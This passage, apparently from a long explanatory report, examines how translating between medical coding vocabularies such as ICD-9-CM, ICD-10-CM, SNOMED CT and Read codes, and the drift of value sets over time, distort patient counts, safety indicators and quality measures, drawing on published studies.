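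In 2013, Andrew Boyd and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago measured how common such problems were. They treated the two tables as a network, with each code as a point and each translation as an arrow, and sorted the codes into five patterns. In a 2015 paper, they repeated the analysis starting from ICD-10-CM, using the 2014 tables.

| Pattern | What it means | ICD-10-CM codes | Share |
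|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Two codes translate only to each other | 4,127 | 6% |
| Class to subclass | One code splits into several narrower ones | 536 | 1% |
| Subclass to class | Several codes merge into a broader one | 7,478 | 11% |
| Convoluted | Codes are entangled, and some translations do not lead back to the start | 57,013 | 82% |
| No mapping | The code has no translation | 669 | 1% |

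The 2013 study started from ICD-9-CM and found far fewer convoluted codes. According to *Study* in Becker's ASC Review, 36% of diagnoses had convoluted mappings, ranging from 5% in hematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries. The figure for ICD-10-CM is higher partly because 39,869 of its codes, more than half the total, concern injuries, poisoning and similar harm, and these translate back to only 1,995 ICD-9-CM codes. Both percentages count every code once, regardless of how often hospitals use it.

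The 2013 team looked at 24,008 emergency department visits and found that convoluted diagnoses accounted for 27% of the costs. That figure is the share of spending attached to codes that somebody would need to check before comparing costs across the changeover, not the share of income that hospitals stood to lose. The share varies by specialty. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* found complex mappings behind up to half of office visits in rheumatology.

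Boyd and colleagues use D24.9, a benign tumor of an unspecified breast, as their example of a convoluted code. ICD-10-CM also has D24.1 for the right breast and D24.2 for the left, while ICD-9-CM had one code for either breast. The 2014 forward table mapped that single code only to D24.1.

| Original ICD-10-CM code | Meaning in ICD-9-CM | Code after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| D24.1, right breast | Benign tumor of breast | D24.1, right breast |
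| D24.2, left breast | Benign tumor of breast | D24.1, right breast |
| D24.9, unspecified breast | Benign tumor of breast | D24.1, right breast |

Under HHS's stated practice, this entry in the forward table should have been D24.9. If a clinic uses the table to convert its old records and combines them with new ones, a search for benign breast tumors that includes all three codes will still find every patient. But a search for tumors of the right breast will also return every old patient whose tumor was in the left. A search for the left breast will return no old patients, so on a graph of the results, left-sided tumors would seem to first appear in October 2015.

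The group is equally convoluted in all three searches, but only two of them produce errors. Boyd's percentages are therefore better read as a guide to where people should check translations than as an error rate. Later studies compared the patients selected before and after translation and found that well-made mappings often caused little error.

### Patient safety indicators

Translation can also change how safe a hospital appears. Patient safety indicators count harmful events such as an object left inside a patient after surgery or an accidental cut during an operation. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, defines them using value sets, and software calculates them from hospitals' administrative data. Public hospital rankings use the results, according to UIC Today's *New ICD-10 coding system may cloud hospital safety*. *Measurement matters*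 examines a Medicare program that penalizes hospitals for conditions patients acquire there and uses PSI-90, a weighted combination of the indicators.

In *Challenges and remediation for Patient Safety Indicators in the transition to ICD-10-CM*, Boyd, Yang and colleagues (2015) tested 23 indicators before the changeover. Their data covered 1,446,581 visits by 38,644 patients to 399 hospitals. They counted events using the ICD-9-CM codes, then translated the codes and counted again. The visits were the same both times, so any difference came from the translation, not the care.

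Only three of the 23 patient safety indicators had equivalent codes in ICD-10, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ICD-10 transition could complicate adverse event reporting, says study*. Fifteen had convoluted mappings, and five were obsolete or had no equivalent. Translation raised some counts and lowered others. In the interview *Patient Safety Indicators Likely To Change Under New ICD-10 Coding*, Yves Lussier, one of the researchers, said that reported rates would change for half the indicators even if the true number of events did not. He considered the decreases more worrying because managers and patients could mistake them for better care.

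The decreases occurred because ICD-10-CM has many correct ways to record an object left in a patient, and the indicator's value set did not include them all. Accidental cuts are difficult for a different reason. Fierce Healthcare's *ICD-10 switch may raise issues for adverse event reporting* explains that the old codes focused on the procedure, while the new ones focus on the organ. The indicator for accidental cuts made up 38% of PSI-90 in the version for fiscal year 2017 but less than 1% in the version for 2018, so a hospital's score could change because of the weights as well as the codes, with no change in safety.

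The study predicted the effect of code lists that the government had proposed before the changeover, and did not measure what hospitals later reported. AHRQ ultimately did not rely on automatic translation. Utter and colleagues led the conversion of its 101 quality indicators, including those for patient safety, and asked 77 clinicians and coding specialists to review the output of the General Equivalence Mappings. The review led to codes being added to or deleted from 115 of the indicators' 212 value sets (54%). Some of the mapped codes applied to the wrong sex, age group or part of the body. The team could not convert a few concepts, so it redesigned the indicators that used them.

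The team also produced two versions of the value sets. A "legacy" version stays as close as possible to the ICD-9-CM definitions, so that hospitals can compare results over time. An "enhanced" version uses the extra detail in ICD-10-CM to measure each concept more accurately, even if that interrupts the trend. The two versions differ in 46 of the 212 value sets, which affects 67 of the 101 indicators because indicators share value sets.

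Medicare's payment groups seem to have been easier to convert. Utter and colleagues cite early research that found minimal impact, because the new groups replicate the old ones and ignore ICD-10's additional detail.

### Trends that broke in October 2015

Once hospitals began using the new codes, researchers could look for sudden changes in real data. Heslin, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *Trends in Opioid-related Inpatient Stays*, studied hospitals in 14 states. Opioid-related stays had been growing by an average of 5.0% a quarter. In the quarter of the changeover, stays rose 14.1%, from 53,422 to 60,936, and then growth slowed to 3.5%.

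The changes differed by type of diagnosis. Stays involving harmful side effects of prescribed opioids rose by 63.2%, while those involving opioid abuse fell by 21.1% and those involving poisoning fell by 12.4%. At the time, 40 states had laws protecting people who call for help when someone overdoses. A researcher evaluating such a law without accounting for the code change might credit it with a fall in poisonings that was mainly due to the new codes.

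A break like this can arise because health really changed, a researcher's value set is wrong, the new codes cover different cases, or coders describe the same patients differently. *Interrupted time series design to evaluate ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding changes*, a Colorado study of emergency visits for brain injury, found a faulty value set. The monthly rate fell from 70.3 visits per 100,000 residents in September 2015 to 29.3 in October. The value set for the earlier years included unspecified head injuries, but the one for the later years did not. When the researchers added the missing code, S09.90, the break disappeared.

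ICD-10-CM introduced 14 codes for unspecified opioid use, which have no equivalent in ICD-9-CM, and 4,041 opioid-related stays in the changeover quarter had one of them. Without those stays, the total would have grown by 6.5%, close to the earlier rate. Heslin and colleagues suggest that the new codes may capture patients whom the old ones missed. But some of these patients might have had an abuse code under ICD-9-CM, or might have had another opioid code in the same record, so 6.5% is a rough estimate.

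New codes also cannot explain the increase among older patients. Both vocabularies have codes for opioid dependence, yet stays with that diagnosis rose by 35.8% in three months among people aged 65 and over, after growing by 0.1% a quarter. Dependence itself is unlikely to have risen that fast. A change in how coders applied the dependence codes seems more likely, although the data cannot confirm it. Moore and Barrett (2017), in *Case Study*, found a similar jump in three states and did not try to separate coding practice from other causes. They also found that hospitals used only about a quarter of the 100 opioid codes in ICD-10-CM during the first year, so the data still lacked much of the promised detail.

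The most direct way to separate these causes is dual coding, in which coders record the same patient's chart in both vocabularies. Because the patient is the same, any disagreement between the two sets of codes and the crosswalk must come from an error in the crosswalk or the coding. But dual coding is expensive, and Utter and colleagues note that measure developers never received a large dataset of this kind. Researchers without dual-coded data can follow AHRQ's *HCUP Recommendations for Reporting Trends* (2017), which advises checking the data quarter by quarter for a break at the changeover before reporting a trend. AHRQ's online graphs of opioid stays have a gap in the line at the changeover.

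### Mapping methods and the approach of ICD-11

Researchers have since built many mappings. Ahmed, Nouredanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping different versions of the international classification of diseases*, reviewed the methods in 25 articles published up to 2023. Twenty-two (88%) used mainly manual methods, three combined manual and automatic methods, and none was fully automatic. "Manual" includes running software on a table made by experts, such as the General Equivalence Mappings, so a person did not necessarily check every code.

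All 25 articles acknowledged that mapping loses information, but 12 (48%) did nothing further about it. Only nine (36%) combined two or more safeguards, such as expert review and falling back to a broader code when no specific one fits. Twelve articles either excluded codes with no match or did not mention them, and their readers cannot tell how many patients the exclusions removed.

There was even less evidence of accuracy. Only three articles used dual-coded data, and only one reported how often its mapping was right. Its method found 70.4% of the correct codes, and 80.2% of the codes it chose were correct. Another article compared the number of cases under the two vocabularies. Depending on the condition, the ICD-10 count ranged from 16.2% to 118.0% of the ICD-9 count. Many articles instead checked whether disease rates stayed smooth across the changeover. Most found that they did, but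 errors can cancel out in a total, as the rises and falls among opioid diagnoses partly did.

These gaps matter because another change of vocabulary has begun. The World Health Organization's member states adopted ICD-11 in 2019, and Ahmed and colleagues say countries and health systems are starting to move to it. American hospitals still use ICD-10-CM. The review found no settled guidance on how to handle codes with several matches or none, and it included hardly any mappings involving ICD-11.

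ICD-11 could reduce one kind of loss because it lets coders attach extension codes to a main "stem" code to record details such as the site, side or severity of a disease. One article in the review used this feature to handle codes with several possible translations. A system that stores the whole combination can keep details that a single code would omit. But a rule that checks only the stem code will ignore them, so hospitals will have to change how their rules process codes as well as which codes they list.

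Boyd and colleagues warned in 2015 that the government did not plan to maintain the General Equivalence Mappings, its tables for translating between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, indefinitely. The 2018 edition was the last, so the tables will be of limited help with newer codes. For example, C78.31, the October 2026 code for cancer that has spread to the larynx, has no official translation back to ICD-9-CM.

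## Whether translation changes which patients are selected, 2018 to 2022

Boyd's mapping patterns show only where translation might cause errors. A more direct test applies the same value set to the same patients before and after translation and compares which patients are selected. The most careful test of this kind found almost no difference.

### Nine value sets in New York

Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, used nine value sets from eMERGE, an American research network that links medical records to genetic data. The sets, written mainly in ICD-9-CM, covered heart failure (in two versions), type 1 and type 2 diabetes, appendicitis, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), cataracts, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis.

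The patients came from a New York hospital database of more than 5 million people. It held about 30 years of ICD-9-CM codes, as well as ICD-10-CM codes from October 2015 onward. The team translated these records into SNOMED CT with crosswalks from OHDSI, an international research collaboration, and rewrote the value sets by hand to match. A value set selected every patient who had ever had one of its codes.

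They made two comparisons. In one, the correct answer was whichever patients the original value set selected from the original ICD-9-CM codes. In the other, the team extended each value set to ICD-10-CM, deciding code by code what its authors had meant to include. They calculated error the same way in both:

error rate = (patients wrongly selected + patients missed) ÷ patients who belong in the group

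The highest error rate was 0.15% for ICD-9-CM data alone and 0.26% for both vocabularies together. The 0.26% is 25 missed patients among the 9,793 with rheumatoid arthritis. The denominator includes only patients with the condition, so the rate is much higher than the 0.0005% that would result from dividing the same 25 errors by all 5 million patients.

Four of the nine value sets (appendicitis, Crohn's disease and both versions of heart failure) selected exactly the right patients. The other five lost accuracy where several ICD codes shared one SNOMED CT concept and the value set included only some of those codes, in which case no translated list can be perfect.

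The ADHD set shows how experts limited translation errors. The set includes ICD-9-CM code 314.0, a general heading, but excludes the more specific 314.00, and both translate to "Child attention deficit disorder". Hospitals cannot bill for 314.0, so few patients should have it. The experts therefore left out the shared concept and missed 19 of 14,399 patients. The automatic methods tested for comparison kept the concept and wrongly added 1,362 patients, an error rate of 9.5%.

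SNOMED CT had one concept for diabetic coma where ICD-9-CM had separate codes for type 1 and type 2, so a code list for type 1 diabetes had to either include both types or leave the concept out. Leaving it out lost 23 patients, while the simplest automatic list kept it and added 108 patients who did not belong.

This work took between an hour and two days per value set, including time spent working out what the original authors had intended. The team also tuned the lists on the same database it used to test them, so error could be higher at another hospital.

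Hripcsak and colleagues note that 0.26% is tiny compared with the 14% of diagnosis codes that earlier research had found to be wrong. That comparison is fair for a study of average patients but less reassuring for a rule that acts on individuals, because translation errors all fall on the same kind of patient. The 23 people missing from the type 1 group were those whose only type 1 code recorded a coma, and an emergency department might care about them more than most patients. Hripcsak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out errors among the most important patients.

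### What automatic lists did with the same records

The simplest automatic method looked up each ICD-9-CM code in the crosswalk and listed its SNOMED CT target. On ICD-9-CM data, errors were below half a percent for every condition except ADHD. But ICD-10-CM codes are often more specific, so they translate to narrower concepts that the list leaves out. When the data contained both vocabularies, the method missed 1,486 of 126,828 patients with type 2 diabetes.

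Including every narrower concept below each target recovered all 1,486 patients but also selected 1,317 who did not belong. The result was much worse for rheumatoid arthritis, where this approach added 25,103 incorrect patients to 9,655 correct ones. This is probably because the original value set included the heading 714, "Rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory polyarthropathies", which covers many other joint diseases.

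Narrower concepts cause fewer problems when a clinician checks the starting concept. Elkheder, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and colleagues (2022), in *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT*, tried to replace British value sets for 276 diseases with one SNOMED CT concept per disease, plus everything below it in the hierarchy. Software suggested candidates and the researchers reviewed them. They found a suitable concept for 257 diseases and tested the results on 500,000 patients.

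For 29 of the 257 diseases, the new definition selected exactly the same patients as the original list. For 135, including those 29, it scored above 0.9 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a list selects everyone it should and nobody else. The single-concept definition of diabetes scored 0.936 and rarely selected a wrong patient, but it still missed 12% of the patients on the original list.

Automatic translation can still be good enough for some purposes. Wu, Gifford and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, used automated methods to assign ICD-10-CM codes to phecodes, the broad diagnosis groups used in genetic research. They then looked for diseases linked to a gene variant that raises the risk of heart disease, in 13,900 adults with codes from both before and after the 2015 changeover. They found the same two known links with both sets of codes, to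 coronary atherosclerosis (odds ratio 1.60 with each) and to chronic ischemic heart disease (1.56 with the old codes and 1.47 with the new).

Those are common diseases in broad groups, so a slightly wrong code often still falls in the right group. Rarer diseases can become indistinguishable within such groups. For example, Nestor and colleagues note that one phecode can cover both IgA nephropathy and membranous nephropathy, two kidney diseases with different causes and treatments. If a gene affects only one of them, including patients with the other will weaken or hide the gene's link to the disease.

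### How osteoarthritis became a metabolic disorder

UK Biobank holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers. Its hospital diagnoses are mostly in ICD-10, but its general practice records, which cover some 230,000 of the volunteers, are in Read codes, an older British vocabulary that SNOMED CT is replacing. Anyone who wants a full medical history has to combine both sets of records.

In *Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes*, Stroganov, Fedarovich and colleagues (2022) translated general practice records using a crosswalk from the National Health Service. They then counted patients under E70, disorders of aromatic amino-acid metabolism, which are rare conditions in which the body cannot process certain components of protein. They found 28 such patients in hospital records and 21,173 in the translated general practice records, or about one in eleven of the volunteers who had general practice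 records.

An earlier poster, *Towards a comprehensive view of diagnoses in UK Biobank by data curation* (Stroganov, Fedarovich and colleagues, 2021), breaks the number down by original code.

| Read code | Meaning | Patients translated to E70 |
|---|---|---|
| XE1DV | Osteoarthritis | 14,144 |
| N05.. | Osteoarthritis and allied disorders | 6,978 |
| All others | Various | 51 |

The crosswalk lists nine ICD-10 targets for XE1DV. Seven are codes for osteoarthritis and related joint or spine conditions. The other two, E70.2 and M36.8, are a pair that coders use together. E70.2 covers disorders of tyrosine metabolism, some of which damage the joints, so the pair is probably intended for the rare patient whose arthritis has that cause. Software that accepts every target assigns the metabolic disorder code to everyone with osteoarthritis. For N05.., the automatic translation produced only the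 pair and no osteoarthritis code.

The crosswalk carries quality flags, but filtering by them makes this case worse. A cautious programmer might drop every target marked "requires checking" and keep only default or alternative targets marked "completely refined", which means that the target code is detailed enough to use as it stands. A code can have this mark and still be the wrong diagnosis. Among the nine targets for XE1DV, only E70.2 and M36.8 pass. The ordinary osteoarthritis code, M19.9, is a default target but lacks the "completely refined" mark, so the filter removes the correct code, leaving only the wrong diagnosis.

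The same filter failed in the opposite direction for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Read has an exact code for it (N100.), and so does ICD-10 (M45). In one version of the vocabulary 190 patients had the Read code, and in the other 463 did. But the crosswalk also pairs N100. with a code for respiratory complications, and only that pairing is marked "completely refined", so the filter translated the spinal disease as a lung disorder. Yet 2,185 patients with the vague Read code "Musculoskeletal disorder" were counted under M45, because that Read code translates to the whole block M00 to M90.

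Ignoring every Read code with several targets would prevent these errors, but it would also lose diagnoses such as ankylosing spondylitis, which has no one-to-one entry in the crosswalk. Someone therefore has to read the entries to find the bad mappings. After the researchers removed them, the E70 count fell from 21,173 to 51, compared with 43 from a fully manual translation.

The 28 hospital patients are an imperfect comparison because they come from all 500,000 volunteers, fewer than half of whom have general practice records. Among those who do, only 13 had E70 in hospital, cancer or death records, according to the 2021 poster. Of the 43 patients in the manual translation, 34 appeared in no other source. A researcher who discarded the general practice data because of the bad crosswalk would therefore have missed most of the real cases.

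To see how typical such errors were, Stroganov and colleagues had two curators translate 1,313 randomly chosen Read codes by hand. Only 60.6% had an exact equivalent in ICD-10-CM, mostly because the Read code was more specific. The automatic translation was right or nearly right for 64.5% of the codes. For 9.3% it returned several target codes, some of them wrong. When the translation went through SNOMED CT, 65.9% of the results were imprecise or missing, compared with 31% for direct translation.

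These percentages give every code equal weight, although two codes accounted for 21,122 false cases of E70. A code-by-code audit is therefore a poor measure of how many patients an error will affect. UK Biobank warns researchers that clinicians have not reviewed the code lists behind its translated "first occurrence" fields, and that the lists are only a "first pass" at finding cases.

### One birth code becomes three concepts

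The software wrongly accepted every alternative that the osteoarthritis crosswalk listed. Accepting every target can cause problems even when the crosswalk is designed for it. All of Us, an American program collecting health and genetic data from a million people, requires hospitals to submit records in OHDSI's format. Klann, Joss and colleagues (2019), in *Data model harmonization for the All Of Us Research Program*, converted records from New England hospitals and found that about 14,000 terms each split into two to five new ones.

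One was ICD-9-CM code V37.0, for a multiple birth in which some of the baby's siblings were born alive and others were stillborn. It becomes three separate SNOMED CT concepts: "multiple birth", "live birth" and "stillbirth". Each describes part of the event, but after translation, a search for any one of them returns records coded V37.0. Klann and colleagues worry about searches for live births. Searches for stillbirths seem even riskier, because V37.0 belongs on the records of babies who were born alive.

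Splitting a code can also add a fact that nobody recorded. For example, the code for childhood obesity produces a diagnosis of childhood obesity and a separate observation that the child's weight is above the 97th percentile. Nothing in the observation indicates to a program that it came from a diagnosis code rather than from weighing the child.

Hripcsak and colleagues also found such splits and considered them easy to handle, because a value set can require all the resulting concepts together. That works if whoever writes the value set knows about the split. OHDSI's format also stores the original code next to its translations, so a rule can check for V37.0 directly. Klann and colleagues' example shows that a search could wrongly return patients, but they did not count how many.

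### Extra patients and an unchanged score

The Charlson comorbidity index combines 17 conditions, such as dementia and kidney disease, into one score that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within a year. Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022), in *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, translated the index's ICD value sets into SNOMED CT. They translated the result back into ICD, compared it with the original value sets and asked clinical experts to review every concept involved in a mismatch.

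After that review, 695 of 5,343 ICD codes (13%) still belonged to only one of the two versions. In 560 cases, several ICD codes had merged into one SNOMED CT concept. Another 123 were retired ICD-10-CM codes without a translation, and 12 had targets that were too vague. The retired codes made no difference because no patient in the data had one.

The experts judged 138 of the 560 merged codes clinically relevant, including codes for migraine with a stroke, which the original list for cerebrovascular disease had left out. They considered the other 422 noise. For example, a concept for kidney disease due to diabetes also brought in codes for diabetes caused by drugs.

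Fortin and colleagues tested both versions on more than 2.7 million patient records from 2013 and 2018. The score hardly changed. Among Medicaid patients in 2013, it averaged 3.75 with the translated lists and 3.60 with the originals, and both versions predicted death about equally well. Some of the groups used to calculate the score changed much more.

| Condition and data | Selected by original list | Selected by translated list | Extra patients, as share of everyone | Extra patients, as share of those selected |
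|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptic ulcer, Medicaid 2013 | 21,419 | 21,419 | 0% | 0% |
| Dementia, Medicaid 2013 | 26,351 | 36,021 | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| Diabetes with complications, Medicaid 2013 | 54,233 | 66,637 | 3.8% | 18.6% |
| Moderate or severe liver disease, private insurers 2018 | 19,882 | 24,232 | 0.4% | 18.0% |

Selecting the extra dementia patients may be an improvement, because the experts judged all four additional codes relevant. The result for diabetes with complications is more worrying, because 181 of the 211 mismatched codes were noise.

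Fortin and colleagues nevertheless report no significant difference for any condition. They used the standardized mean difference, which divides the gap between two percentages by a typical standard deviation, and counted anything up to 0.10 as balanced. This threshold is lenient for uncommon conditions. If a translation doubled a group from 1% to 2% of patients, the gap would be 0.01 and the standard deviation about 0.12, which gives 0.08, so the group would count as balanced even if half its members were wrongly included.

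### Why rare groups suffer most

The New York and UK Biobank results differ partly because experts rewrote the value sets in the New York study, while software accepted a crosswalk's targets in the UK Biobank study. Group size also matters, because a few dozen errors hardly affect a group of thousands but can badly distort one with only a few dozen true members. The smallest group in the New York study, Crohn's disease, had 4,679 patients.

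In a hypothetical database of 100,000 patients, 10,000 have a common disease and 20 have a rare one. A crosswalk wrongly adds 50 people to each group and misses nobody.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| True patients | 10,000 | 20 |
| Wrongly added | 50 | 50 |
| Errors as share of all 100,000 patients | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Errors as share of those selected | 0.5% | 71% |

If a share *p* of all patients have the disease and the translation wrongly adds a further share *e*, the fraction of selected patients who do not have the disease is *e* ÷ (*p* + *e*). For the same overall error rate *e*, this fraction is close to zero when *p* is much larger than *e* and close to one when *p* is much smaller.

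The error rate of the failed automatic list for rheumatoid arthritis depends heavily on the denominator. The 25,103 patients it wrongly selected are about 0.5% of everyone in the New York database, 72% of the patients it selected and 260% of the patients who belonged in the group. The first figure might satisfy someone checking the database as a whole, but a clinic that wrote to everyone on the list would need the second, because nearly three of every four letters would go to the wrong person.

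In UK Biobank, the errors also came from a common disease, osteoarthritis. At least 21,122 of the 21,173 people selected for E70 (99.8%) were selected wrongly. E70 covers metabolic disorders so rare that even a small fraction of osteoarthritis patients would outnumber the true cases, and the crosswalk moved thousands of them into the group. If it had instead moved the few dozen people with a true metabolic disorder into osteoarthritis, the osteoarthritis count would have risen by a fraction of a percent, and the error would have been hard to notice.

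Anyone using a crosswalk could therefore check it with little effort by listing the original codes that map to each target code, with the number of patients each contributes, and reading the list from the top. For E70, the first two entries would both have been "osteoarthritis".

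## Value sets that change after a rule is written, 2018 to 2024

A check like that covers only the editions in use at the time. Vocabularies keep changing, and many rules name a value set without listing its codes. This can lead to value-set drift, in which the codes in the set change over time and so do the cases it covers.

### How a rule gets its codes

Many American quality measures take their value sets from the Value Set Authority Center (VSAC), a public repository. The measure contains only an identifier for each value set. The identifier refers to a definition, which may be a typed list or a formula. The National Library of Medicine's *Value Set Definitions and Expansions* explains that VSAC computes a list of codes, called an expansion, by applying the definition to particular editions of the vocabularies.

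VSAC always offers an expansion named "Latest" and recalculates it when a vocabulary publishes a new edition. For drugs, that can happen every month because RxNorm has monthly releases. According to HL7's *Artifact Manifest*, other servers also typically use the newest edition they have unless the request names another.

HL7 gives the example of a measure drafted in January 2021, when the newest SNOMED CT edition is from September 2020. By the time the measure comes out in May, the March 2021 edition has replaced the September one, and hospitals that calculate their results for 2022 will use even later editions. The same measure can then give different results for the same records.

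Some of this change is deliberate, since a formula is meant to pick up newly added codes that a typed list would miss. *SNOMED CT Concept Hierarchies for Computable Clinical Phenotypes* compared typed lists downloaded from VSAC in the fall of 2018 with formulas for the same 10 conditions. The typical typed list lacked 65% of the concepts that the formula included, and 35% of the diagnosis terms that clinicians could select in the record system. Many of the missing concepts may be rare, so the share of patients missed may be smaller than these figures.

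A typed list can lose codes, though not gain them, without anyone editing it. The National Library of Medicine's *VSAC Automatic Updates* says that when a drug leaves the market and RxNorm makes its code inactive, the next automatic update excludes the code from the value set. The library warns that these updates may differ significantly from what a particular program intends, and that the organizations responsible for the value sets have not endorsed them for such use. VSAC also keeps only the newest automatic expansion, following a change that the National Library of Medicine (2017) announced, so a hospital that used last year's expansion can reproduce its results only if it saved a copy.

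### Why retired codes have to stay

Suppose a rule recommends a heart scan for anyone who has taken a certain weight-loss drug in the past ten years. The manufacturer then withdraws the drug because it damages heart valves, and the drug's code becomes inactive. If the rule uses a value set that updates automatically, the update removes the inactive code. The rule then misses patients whose records still contain that code, just when doctors have the most reason to check for past use of the drug.

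According to the eCQI Resource Center, a federal site for electronic quality measures, authors must include retired codes in the value set's definition when a rule looks back past a vocabulary update. They must also confirm that the expansion's settings handle a retired code by going back to the last edition in which it was active. Doing only one of these may not be enough.

Klann, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *A numerical similarity approach for using retired Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes*, measured how many previously used codes were missing from a current release. CPT, the American vocabulary for billing medical procedures, changes every year, and its publisher removes retired codes from new releases. The team compared the 2014 release with 15 years of records for 3 million patients at two Boston hospitals. Of the 8,262 CPT codes in the records, the release lacked 573,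 which had been used a total of 6.5 million times.

Code changes had already affected a study of pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare disease of the arteries in the lungs. Several hospitals ran the study's selection rule and found no matching patients. Klann and colleagues report in one place that the rule lacked retired codes common in older records. In another, they report that its code for right heart catheterization, an important test for the disease, had been retired at the end of 2010, so the rule selected no recent patients. A rule with codes from only one period can have either fault, so a study that spans a code change needs both the old and new codes.

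To repair the gaps, the team used the numbering of CPT, in which nearby codes usually describe similar procedures. Software put each retired code in the narrowest numbered category that contained it. Code 850, anesthesia for a Caesarean section, falls within 100–1999 (all anesthesia), 800–882 (the lower abdomen) and 840–851 (operations inside the lower abdomen), so the software put it in the last of these. About 96% of the 573 codes landed in a reasonable category, but often not the ideal one. A clinician who checked 171 placements moved 82 of them, mostly to a more specific category. Cimino had wanted the digits of a code to carry no information, but they gave the team its only practical way to recover what the publisher had deleted.

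Keeping an old code is risky if somebody later reuses it for something else, as happens with American drug package codes. PQA, which develops measures of medication use, gives each drug code in its value sets a start and an end date. A prescription claim counts only if its date falls between them, so a reused code does not identify the wrong drug.

### Errors in official quality measures

Value sets can also contain errors before any drift begins. In *Issues in creating and maintaining value sets for clinical quality measures*, Winnenburg and Bodenreider (2012) audited 113 measures that the National Quality Forum, an American standards organization, published in December 2011. They extracted 163,788 codes from 1,463 value sets and checked whether each code was correctly formed, existed in its vocabulary and was current.

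About 5% of the codes were invalid, and they affected 19% of the value sets and 79% of the measures. The share of measures was so high because each measure used about 13 value sets on average, and one invalid code in any of them counted as affecting the measure. Half of the measures had errors in fewer than 10% of their value sets.

The audit also found 67 duplicate value sets and 10 nearly identical pairs. It measured similarity as the number of codes two sets share divided by the number of distinct codes across both, and looked for results above 0.9. Duplicates make drift harder to control because someone may correct one copy but not the other. Winnenburg and Bodenreider proposed a single authoritative repository, a role VSAC now fills.

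The audit counted codes rather than patients, so it cannot show how far the errors changed any hospital's score. Cholan, Weiskopf and colleagues (2018) came closer to measuring that effect in *Specifications of Clinical Quality Measures and Value Set Vocabularies Shift Over Time*. They calculated four measures in a registry of patient data, using the official 2015, 2016 and 2017 versions of each. Performance rates changed by up to 5.32% from one version to another, and for key conditions a newer version selected up to 28% new patients.

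Those are the largest changes, not typical ones. The updates altered the measures' logic as well as their codes, so the 5.32% does not measure value-set drift alone.

In an earlier study, *From Concepts and Codes to Healthcare Quality Measurement* (2017), the same group (Cholan, Weiskopf and colleagues) examined a measure of how many patients at high risk of a heart attack or stroke take a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Two developers had independently written value sets for it, one for a research program and one for CMS. The researchers applied both developers' value sets to five primary care clinics in Oregon with almost 47,000 patients, and kept the logic the same to isolate the effect of the codes.

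| Group | Patients, research codes | Patients, CMS codes | On a statin, research codes | On a statin, CMS codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole measure | 4,451 | 4,204 | 71.9% | 72.7% |
| Narrowed or blocked arteries | 2,305 | 1,628 | 78.2% | 81.7% |
| Stroke | 684 | 753 | 68.1% | 68.9% |
| Heart attack | 110 | 258 | 87.3% | 79.8% |

The overall rates differ by only 0.8 percentage points, but the rates for heart attack patients differ by 7.5. The overall rates are close partly because a patient needs to qualify in only one group. The research developer put 70 codes for blocked blood flow to the brain under artery disease, while CMS put codes from the same series under stroke. Patients with those codes count toward the overall measure either way, but a clinic that used the stroke group to decide whom to call would get a different list depending on whose codes it used.

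For heart attacks, the research value set included only codes for a first episode of care, while CMS's also included later and unspecified episodes. The researchers could think of no good reason for the restriction. They later learned that its developer had corrected the research value set in 2016, making it identical to CMS's. The value set's identifier had not changed, so they could have learned of the correction only by looking up that value set by hand.

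The comparison covers a single measure and is between two developers rather than two dates. But the 2016 correction created the same difference between earlier and later versions of the value set. A clinic that downloaded it in 2015 and one that downloaded it in 2017 would both have had the right identifier, but they could have reported noticeably different rates for the same heart attack patients. Medicare was then preparing to base part of clinicians' pay on such measures.

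### Stored definitions in the OHDSI network

Researchers in the OHDSI collaboration share stored definitions that select patients for studies. A hospital translates its codes into standard concepts, mostly from SNOMED CT, and then puts each record in a table for its type, or "domain", such as conditions or observations. A definition selects concepts, often with all the concepts below them in the hierarchy.

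A new vocabulary release can affect a definition in several ways. The crosswalk may map an original code to a different concept, or a concept may move within the hierarchy. A concept may also move to another domain, in which case the definition still includes it but may search the wrong table.

N3C is a national project that pools American COVID-19 records. In 2021, a participating hospital pointed out that the project's definition of a COVID patient, then almost a year old, contained retired concepts (Kostka 2021, *Egg on face*). A vocabulary update had retired them, and the definition's authors had not noticed. Kostka could not work out from the release notes which update was responsible.

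Seinen and Rijnbeek (2022), in *Vocabulary Versioning*, built an archive from 43 versions of the OHDSI vocabularies that they had downloaded between March 2020 and June 2022, because users could download only the newest version at the time. In one of their examples, the concept for suspected COVID-19 moved from conditions to observations in June 2020. A study that looked for it only among conditions would have stopped finding these patients in newly converted data.

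*An Evaluation of the Impact of Vocabulary Evolution on Established Phenotypes* (DeFalco, Molinaro and Blacketer, 2022) presented a script that expands each definition with two vocabulary versions and compares the resulting lists. In a published sample of eight definitions, the newer version added 274 concepts, 179 of them to a single definition, and removed one concept. The script does not need to run the definitions on patient data, so it is a low-effort way to decide which ones a person should review.

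Dymshyts, DeFalco and colleagues, in *Evaluating the impact of different vocabulary versions on cohort definitions and CDM* (2024), applied a more detailed check to OHDSI's public library. Of its 599 definitions, 343 (57%) had at least one change or other problem. Across the library, 2,665 original codes had been added to value sets and 854 had dropped out. Another 114 concepts had changed domain, and 630 concepts named in the definitions were no longer standard. The tool researchers use to edit definitions showed none of this, because the stored text had not changed.

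Many of the additions were corrections. ICD-9-CM code 626.2, "Excessive or frequent menstruation", used to map to a broad concept for menstrual bleeding that the definition of heavy menstrual bleeding did not include. The crosswalk now maps it to a specific concept that the definition includes. The code appears 29.7 million times in the databases the team could check, so the old definition could have missed many women.

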